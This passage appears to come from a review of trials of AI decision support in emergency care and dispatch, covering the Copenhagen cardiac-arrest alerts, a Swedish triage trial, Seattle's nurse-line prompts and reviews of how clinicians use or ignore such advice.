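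The radiology result suggests that doctors chose when to use the system. Yesil thinks they turned to it for complex decisions. It may also have saved them work when they had to explain a case to another department.

The study provides fairly good evidence about use in this one department, at least in the first month, but much less about decisions, because all 99 appropriate outputs could have matched what the doctors already planned. Reviewers found only one inappropriate output in the sample, so the study also provides almost no evidence about what doctors do with wrong advice, and *w* from the first section remains unknown.

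Length of stay is an imprecise measure of decision quality. It depends on waits for laboratory results, scans and beds, which recommendations cannot shorten much, and a better decision can lengthen a stay, as when a doctor keeps a patient for a second blood test instead of sending them home. Low use also reduces the average effect. If doctors opened the system for about half the patients and it saved 20 minutes each time, the average stay would fall by only about 10 minutes. The result for consultations is compatible with anything from about 20 minutes saved to one minute added.

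The absence of adverse events is only partly reassuring. If half of the 1,138 patients were in the AI unit and doctors opened the system for half of those, about 285 patients had a doctor who saw its advice. With no events in 285 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Doctors probably opened the AI system more often for difficult cases, so comparing patients for whom they opened it with other patients would not be fair. Researchers would need to record what the doctor intended before opening it, what it recommended and what the doctor then did. They could compare those decisions with the judgement of experts who did not know whether the doctor had used AI.

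Even an excellent system helps less as doctors use it less. If opening it raised the share of correct decisions by 8 percentage points, the average gain would fall from 5.4 points at 68% use to 2.4 points at 30%. The loss would be greater if doctors make more mistakes late in a shift, when they opened the system least.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An older trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), tested an alert that staff did not have to open. When someone's heart stops, the caller needs to start chest compressions at once, so the dispatcher has to recognize the cardiac arrest from the caller's description. The software monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019 and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from the words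 so far. If the probability passed a threshold, the software could put a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who heeded it were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

The software randomly showed or hid the alert in 5,242 flagged calls. The main analysis included only the 654 calls that turned out to be about a cardiac arrest and met other conditions, such as nobody having started compressions before the call.

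| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A rough interval for the difference in recognition runs from 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 better. The alerts do not seem to have made dispatchers faster either. On average, dispatchers recognized the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared.

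The trial had little room to show a benefit. Of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls that the software processed, dispatchers recognized 77.5% and the software 85.0%. But the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, which were also easier for dispatchers to recognize. Dispatchers recognized 90.5% of these without help, so a perfect response to the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the trial was designed to detect.

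Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not following the alerts, a form of under-reliance. They regret not training the dispatchers more and think dispatchers need to gain confidence in the software. But the dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, because only 17.8% were correct.

Alerts that contradicted the dispatcher were right even less often. In the two groups together, dispatchers failed to recognize 54 arrests that the software had flagged. There were also 4,283 false alerts, and for 1,519 of those calls the dispatcher had sent something less than a full cardiac-arrest response. So when the software flagged a cardiac arrest and the dispatcher did not think there was one, the alert was right in roughly 54 of 1,573 calls, or 3%. Following every alert would have meant about 28 additional full responses for each additional arrest recognized. That may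 be worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes, and it would have increased the number of emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%. But a dispatcher who acts only on alerts that are probably right will usually ignore one that contradicts their own judgment.

Two features of the trial make the alerts' effect harder to judge. The same dispatchers worked both with and without visible alerts, so what they learned from the alerts could have improved their performance when the alerts were hidden. The researchers also removed false alerts from the main comparison, so that comparison cannot show whether visible false alerts led dispatchers to send ambulances unnecessarily.

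*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews later studies of software that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls. In one evaluation, the software recognized arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. Another study found that when such software missed an arrest, the caller had often described the symptoms misleadingly, said that the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language. These problems would also mislead dispatchers, so the software is likely to be least useful in some of the calls where they most need help.

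### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers usually followed the advice

The second randomized trial in dispatch had a more encouraging result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centres from 2021 to 2024. When an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for one, the dispatcher selected those patients on the screen and pressed a button. At random, the screen either marked the patient with the highest predicted risk or showed nothing. The mark was red when the model was confident and orange otherwise. In both groups, the dispatcher then spoke to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided where to send the ambulance.

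The researchers used the National Early Warning Score as the ground truth. They calculated this standard measure from the first vital signs that the ambulance crew or hospital recorded. A choice was correct if no other patient in the comparison had a higher score. Ties counted as correct, so choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
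| Comparisons | 585 | 660 |
| Dispatcher chose the model's highest-risk patient | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Dispatcher chose correctly | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Median time from the comparison to sending the ambulance | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

The first percentage row shows why researchers should record the model's predictions even when dispatchers can't see them. Dispatchers agreed with the model 80.9% of the time when its choice was visible and 54.0% of the time when it was hidden. The display therefore cut disagreements from 46.0% to 19.1% of comparisons, so dispatchers switched to the model's choice in about 58% of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen differently. In the pediatric trauma experiment, clinicians changed only 18% of the answers that the advice contradicted.

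Dispatchers who always followed the model would have been right 72.2% of the time. The formula from the trauma experiment, gain = *f* × (*a* − *u*), predicts an improvement of 0.58 × (72.2 − 62.5), or 5.7 percentage points, and the trial found 5.8. The formula assumes that people follow right and wrong advice equally readily. The close match therefore suggests that the dispatchers could not tell which suggestions to reject, but the numbers are too uncertain to prove it.

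The results for the coloured marks were similar. The model's choice was correct 78.5% of the time when the mark was red and 67.4% when it was orange, but dispatchers followed the two almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Like the heat maps in the X-ray experiment, the colours could have shown staff which advice to treat with more caution, but staff do not seem to have used them that way.

The overall improvement was barely statistically significant (odds ratio 1.28, interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues estimated some missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they warn that different random numbers can make the result non-significant. They stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 comparisons because it had to be included in a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers may also have repeated some comparisons in the hope of seeing a prediction, which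 would explain why more comparisons ended up in the group with predictions. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high. The time saving is large, but Spangler and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

Unlike the Danish dispatchers, the Swedish ones had several reasons to use the advice, any of which could account for the difference between the two trials. They asked for it themselves when they had to choose. Every suggestion named a patient who needed an ambulance anyway, so none could be a false alarm, and following a bad suggestion meant a longer wait for someone a nurse had already judged to be at low risk. The advice was also right far more often than the Copenhagen alerts were.

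### Prompts on live calls in Seattle

Some services have put AI advice into routine use with less evaluation. The Seattle Fire Department uses software from the Danish company Corti that listens to all of the city's medical emergency calls. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, was one of the researchers in the Copenhagen trial. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that since December 2023 the software has prompted dispatchers to transfer callers with apparently minor problems to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. The department does not penalize dispatchers who ignore the prompts.

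Dispatchers sent 32% more calls to the nurse line, so the prompts may well have influenced them. Sayre had also hoped that different dispatchers would start to use the nurse line at similar rates, but they did not. The department has no figures on whether callers are better or worse off.

The 32% figure measures use, like the 68% and 30% for SHAKED, and would be the same whether the additional callers had sore throats or early heart attacks. Wrong advice is also more dangerous in Seattle than in Copenhagen, because it can keep an ambulance from someone who needs one, whereas a false cardiac-arrest alert sends an unnecessary ambulance. Patients on the nurse line may wait hours for transport if they turn out to need it. In 2022, before the prompts began, one caller waited more than ten hours and was later found dead. An evaluation would need to follow the diverted callers and count how many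 soon needed emergency care, ideally with the prompts switched on and off at random. Sayre wants to extend the prompts to more urgent calls.

### How common live evaluations are

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies published between January 2015 and February 2025. Of the 20 that gave information about evaluation, eight tested a system live or prospectively, seven used only old records, and the rest mostly asked people for their views or looked back after a system had been introduced.

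Eight in 20 probably overstates how often researchers test emergency AI in live use, because the review searched specifically for work on implementation and would have missed many studies that only developed a model. The "live or prospective" category is also broad and could include silent comparisons like those of bleeding patients.

Dispatch research has even fewer live tests. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven developed models from past records, and none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. Only two, the trials in Copenhagen and Sweden, randomized calls or patients. SHAKED's design is weaker than a randomized trial, but evaluations like it, with real patients and a comparison group, are still unusual.

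In their review, Saleem and colleagues found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with links to the electronic record, a design that suits how staff work, and clinician involvement than with the algorithm's accuracy alone. SHAKED fits this pattern, since doctors did not keep using it even though its output was accurate. The review also describes a study across 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found AI output harder to interpret. If this is common, some of the staff who could benefit most from advice will be among those least able to use it.

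### When emergency doctors respond to alerts

Timing may partly explain why clinicians did not always use the tools. *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making* (Born, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) analysed 83 studies of computer systems in emergency departments. Most covered conventional alerts, guidelines and record systems, not modern AI. The paper noted whether information reached the doctor before or after a working diagnosis, and whether it appeared automatically or the doctor had to look it up.

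| Type of support | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|
| Alert before a diagnosis | 6 of 18 |
| Information to look up before a diagnosis | 8 of 9 |
| Alert about an unnecessary scan, after a diagnosis | 16 of 17 |
| Alert about a medicine or dose, after a diagnosis | 11 of 11 |
| Voluntary education about scans, after a diagnosis | 0 of 2 |

Born and colleagues explain the pattern by the amount of information doctors face. At first, doctors take in a great deal at once and rely on pattern recognition and memorized checklists. They ignore an alert as one more interruption, although they will look up something they know they need. After a diagnosis, they have less to take in, and an alert that appears as they order a scan or a drug concerns what they are already doing. Among the early alerts meant to improve adherence to guidelines, those that succeeded recommended one action, such as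 a particular blood test, while those that failed recommended several.

The review excluded systems that act before a doctor assesses the patient, so it applies to dispatch and triage only by analogy. The Copenhagen alert reached dispatchers while they were still questioning the caller, and it had little effect. The Swedish tool gave a suggestion on request, about a single choice. TriageGO also gives advice early, but the nurse has to choose a triage level for every patient, and the advice is a single number that is quick to read. In the TraumaFlow study, the advice arrived during the busiest part of the patient's care, and teams neither carried out nor discussed almost half of the recommendations.

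SHAKED fits less well with the idea that busy doctors ignore alerts but willingly look things up. If that idea is right, doctors should have kept using a system they open themselves as the shift went on. Perhaps looking up a dose takes a few seconds, whereas reading a full set of recommendations about a patient means thinking through the case again.

The pattern in the table may also be partly due to what each group of studies measured. Seven of the 12 early alerts that failed aimed to reduce deaths, admissions or length of stay, which depend on many things besides one alert. Most of the later alerts were meant to change an order the doctor was placing at that moment, such as a scan or a prescription. It is much easier to show that a doctor cancelled a scan than that fewer patients died. To separate the effect of timing from that of the outcome measured, researchers would have to randomly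 assign doctors to see the same alert early or late, and judge both groups by the same decisions.
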